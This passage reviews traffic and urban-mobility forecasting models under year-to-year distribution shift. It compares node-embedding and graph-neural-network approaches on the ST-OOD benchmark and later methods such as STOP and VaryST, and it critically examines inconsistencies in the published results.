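Memorised identity is enough to cause large errors, but it may not be the only cause. On traffic flow, STID's later error was 36.76, about the same as the 36.80 to 38.92 of four models that also combine information across sensors. Graph WaveNet and STAEformer had lower errors than STID.

The GNNs' extra error on the pedestrian data seems to have a second cause. In the training year, STID and D²STGNN had almost the same MAE, 27.85 and 27.82. In the later year, STID's rose to 38.54 and D²STGNN's to 46.70. Three other GNNs, Graph WaveNet, STGCN and AGCRN, reached 48.53, 54.53 and 57.94. Removing STID's embeddings made only a small difference on this dataset, so most of the GNNs' extra error must have another source. A plausible source is links between counting points that no longer held, although D²STGNN also differs from STID in many other ways.

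STGCN's MAE of 69.17 on traffic flow is not clean evidence against message passing, though it looks like the clearest case because the benchmark's description of the model mentions no node embeddings. Some implementations of STGCN contain normalisation layers with a separate scale and shift for each sensor. Like node embeddings, these parameters can store a sensor's usual level, and the published description does not rule them out.

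A clean test would independently vary whether a model has parameters for individual sensors and whether it receives data from other sensors. STID and the MLP cover the two cases without data from other sensors. We still need to compare the same GNN with and without sensor-specific parameters, using the same training and test years for both versions. STID's low error in the 2026 audit of traffic benchmarks shows that data from neighbouring sensors is often unnecessary over a few weeks, but it does not show that this data makes forecasts worse after a year.

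### Matching sensors between years

A change in the order of the sensors, rather than a change in the city, could explain the traffic-flow result. If the later data listed the same sensors in a different order, STID would apply one sensor's embedding to another's readings, and a GNN would combine readings from the wrong neighbours. The MLP, WaveNet and the LSTM would be unaffected, because they treat every sensor alike. The results show exactly this pattern. Kendall's τ would not distinguish this from a real change in the city, since mislabelled sensors would also change which places appear busier than their neighbours.

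The same team tested models on more road networks in a companion paper, *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They used four Californian datasets, including the one in ST-OOD (PEMS08), and collected data from the same dates a year later. The table shows the MAE in the training year and the later year.

| Dataset | Graph WaveNet | AGCRN | MTGNN |
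|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03, 2018 to 2019 | 14.37 / 16.14 | 15.41 / 18.87 | 15.26 / 18.88 |
| PEMS04, 2018 to 2019 | 18.53 / 33.16 | 19.24 / 45.64 | 19.93 / 48.08 |
| PEMS07, 2017 to 2018 | 20.10 / 33.52 | 21.69 / 56.17 | 21.92 / 52.36 |
| PEMS08, 2016 to 2017 | 14.55 / 34.86 | 14.90 / 48.57 | 14.70 / 47.00 |

The errors rose by 12–24% on PEMS03 but by 67–226% on the other three datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to relations between sensors, which changed little on PEMS03. They also describe the sensors as identical in both years, but the files may not list them in the same order. If the order matched between years only on PEMS03, that would produce the same pattern of errors.

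Two simple checks could settle the question. One is to shuffle the sensors in the training year's test data and see whether STID's error rises to about its level in the later year. The other is to compare each sensor's average week in the two years. If many sensors' average weeks in the later year look much more like a different sensor's earlier week than their own, the labels are probably wrong. The experiment would then still show that STID depends on knowing which sensor is which, but it would not measure how much a year of real change matters.

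The New York speed data separately support a real effect. Removing STID's embeddings also helped there. In the companion paper, which followed the city for longer, Graph WaveNet's MAE was 4.77 in 2019, 6.79 in 2020, 7.41 in 2021 and 5.99 in 2022. STAEformer's was 4.70, 6.15, 7.16 and 6.02 in the same years. The decline in 2022 suggests that part of the shift was temporary and due to the pandemic, because errors would have grown each year if the models' age were the only cause.

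The pandemic also limits what ST-OOD can show about ordinary years, because four of its six datasets compare 2019 with 2020. The other two are traffic flow, where the MLP was far ahead, and taxi trips, where STID was far ahead. The traffic flow test covers only 13 days and the speed test only 19. Wang and colleagues ran each model twice, with the settings its developers recommend, so small differences, such as 1.91 against 1.92 on shared bikes, are not evidence that one model is better.

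Some details of the benchmark also conflict. Its summary lists 609 bike stations in 2019 and 2020, while the data description gives 585 stations in 2013 and 2014. The summary also lists 2017 and 2018 as the test years for traffic flow, although the data come from 2016 and 2017. Wang and colleagues write that all models became much worse in the later year, yet three models became more accurate on New York speeds. None of these conflicts would explain the main result, but they make an independent replication more important. The companion paper is not independent, because it comes from the same team.

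### Methods built for shift

ST-OOD also includes three methods by other researchers for handling shifts in city data. CaST is designed to separate the influence of the period from the readings, much like the causal method for hidden environments in node classification. CauSTG searches for trained weights that stay stable under different conditions. STONE changes the links between sensors during training to simulate altered sensor networks, and favours solutions whose loss varies little across them. The table gives their MAE in the training year and the later year.

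| Dataset | STONE | CaST | CauSTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow | 17.84 / 17.85 | 23.73 / 22.52 | 26.04 / 24.72 |
| Traffic speed | 5.21 / 5.65 | 6.93 / 7.13 | 7.61 / 7.83 |
| Pedestrians | 30.76 / 49.22 | 40.91 / 62.15 | 44.89 / 68.23 |
| Shared bikes | 1.34 / 3.06 | 1.78 / 3.87 | 1.95 / 4.25 |
| Taxi trips | 17.37 / 17.62 | 23.11 / 22.24 | 25.36 / 24.41 |
| 311 calls | 2.15 / 2.20 | 2.86 / 2.78 | 3.14 / 3.05 |

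In Wang and colleagues' figures for the later year, STONE had a lower error than STID on four of the six datasets, which contradicts their conclusion that STID outperformed these methods on most tasks. But STONE did worse than the plain MLP on four datasets, and on pedestrians and shared bikes its errors were higher than those of both STID and the MLP. Wang and colleagues suggest that STONE holds up because it underfits, meaning it learns too little from the training data. STONE was indeed less accurate than STID in the training year on every dataset, although by only 3% on 311 calls.

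A more serious problem is that the errors reported for STONE, CaST and CauSTG differ by constant factors. On all six datasets, CaST's error is 1.33 times STONE's in the training year and 1.26 times in the later year, while CauSTG's is about 1.46 and 1.39 times STONE's. The RMSE figures have the same ratios. Separately trained models would not differ by the same factor on pedestrians in Zurich and taxis in Chicago, so at most one of the three columns can contain independent measurements. The results for the 13 main models do not have this pattern.

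The companion paper gives different figures for some of the same tests. On New York speeds, STONE's MAE rises from 4.75 to 6.80 in the companion paper, but from 5.21 to 5.65 in ST-OOD. The three methods also differ from one another by exactly 0.05 in each of the four years. For these reasons, neither paper is a sound basis for judging whether these methods work.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that replaces a model's single learned graph with a mixture of several. Each graph, or expert, specialises in a part of the day, such as the morning rush hour. During training, the model has to imitate one expert's graph by combining the others, which prepares it for conditions that no single expert has learned. At test time, the current readings determine each expert's share of the mixture.

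On PEMS08, the experts reduced Graph WaveNet's later-year MAE from 34.86 to 17.14 and STAEformer's from 32.96 to 17.03, without making either less accurate in the training year. On nearly the same test, the plain MLP had a later-year MAE of 16.23 but was less accurate than both models in the training year. If the figures are right, the experts offer a better compromise between the two years than removing the embeddings does. However, the later-year results for STAEformer with experts on PEMS07 must contain an error, because the MAE is 24.16 and the RMSE is 23.29, and an RMSE can never be smaller than the MAE of the same forecasts. The largest improvement that Wang and colleagues report, 56.72%, comes from this RMSE.

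### Fewer direct messages

More recent methods come from other teams and use different data. In *Robust Spatio-Temporal Centralized Interaction for OOD Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) blame message passing between individual sensors. Their model, STOP, lets sensors exchange information only through a few shared units. Each unit takes a weighted average over the sensors, and each sensor then receives a weighted average over the units. With 170 sensors and eight units, this takes 2,720 links, counting both directions, compared with 28,730 if every sensor were linked directly to every other.

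This design makes a model less dependent on any single sensor. If sensor A disappears from the network, its direct neighbours in a GNN lose one of their few sources of information, while the units in STOP still average over all the other sensors. Training also disrupts the exchange at random and concentrates on the disruptions that cause the highest loss. The uniform average in the earlier traffic experiment is an extreme version of this design, with a single unit and equal weights.

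Compared with 14 other models on six datasets, STOP reduced error by up to 17.01% under shift and 18.44% on sensors absent from training. Removing messages between nodes also improved some older GNNs' forecasts under shift. This is more direct evidence than ST-OOD provides that using neighbours can hurt forecasts, and it suggests that both causes matter.

Another approach is to correct a model during use as it becomes outdated. *Learning with Calibration* (2025) describes a way to do this by adjusting forecasts at test time. In one test, the method improved the forecasts of a version of STONE trained on traffic from January to August 2019 and tested on November and December 2020, both across all sensors and on new ones. This approach can respond to changes that no training data could have revealed, such as the new bypass, but only after they begin to affect the readings.

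### Identity from recent readings

A model can also infer what kind of place a sensor is from its recent record, without memorising it. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Spatio-Temporal Forecasting Beyond the Closed-World Setting*, do this in a model called VaryST. For traffic, it reads the last 2,016 values of each sensor, which is one week at five-minute intervals. A small Transformer condenses the week into a vector *s*ᵢ, and the model represents the sensor as

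$$a_i=s_i+e_{\text{time of day}}+e_{\text{day of week}}+e_{\text{position in graph}}$$

No term is specific to one sensor, so the same weights work for sensors that were not in the training data. When the bypass reduces the usual flow at B from 40 to 20 cars a minute, the average over the past week falls to 30 after three and a half days and to 20 after seven. STID's embedding would still represent a flow of 40 until someone retrained the model.

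VaryST also chooses its neighbours by their recent behaviour. For each sensor, it selects the 64 others with the most similar vectors, using the score

$$\kappa_{ij}=\exp\big(-\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert^2\big)$$

A second Transformer combines these 64 with the sensor's own recent readings, its summary of the week and an average over all sensors. If the relations between places change, the selection can change with them. During training, the model also hides the parts of the past week that it relies on most, so it learns to predict without them.

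Guo and colleagues trained VaryST on Californian traffic from 2011 and tested it on each year from 2012 to 2017 without retraining. Its MAE was 16–22% lower than STOP's every year. The sensor network grew during this period, so models with a fixed embedding for each sensor could not have covered the new sensors without additional training.

VaryST also transferred between road networks. Its MAE on PEMS04 was 5.3% higher after training on a different network than after training on PEMS04 itself. For STD-PLM, which adapts a pretrained language model to traffic data, the increase was 63.9%. This result does not support Wang and colleagues' suggestion that large language models might be inherently suited to shifts in city data.

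Replacing memorised identity did not make VaryST less accurate in-distribution. On PEMS08 it had an MAE of 12.89, compared with 13.42 for a version of STID that also received a full week of readings. On PEMS03, removing the long history raised VaryST's MAE from 13.95 to 15.95. The trade-off between accuracy in the two years in ST-OOD may therefore be avoidable, because a model can use information about each sensor without storing it permanently in its weights.

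The evidence for this is incomplete. Guo and colleagues adapted six of the competing models to a week of input, but not STOP. Some of VaryST's advantage over STOP may therefore come from the longer input, as happened with the linear forecasters and the early Transformers. The six-year test also lacks a per-node MLP with the same week of history. Such a model could also infer a sensor's usual level from the readings, so comparing it with VaryST would show whether the 64 other sensors still improve forecasts years after training.
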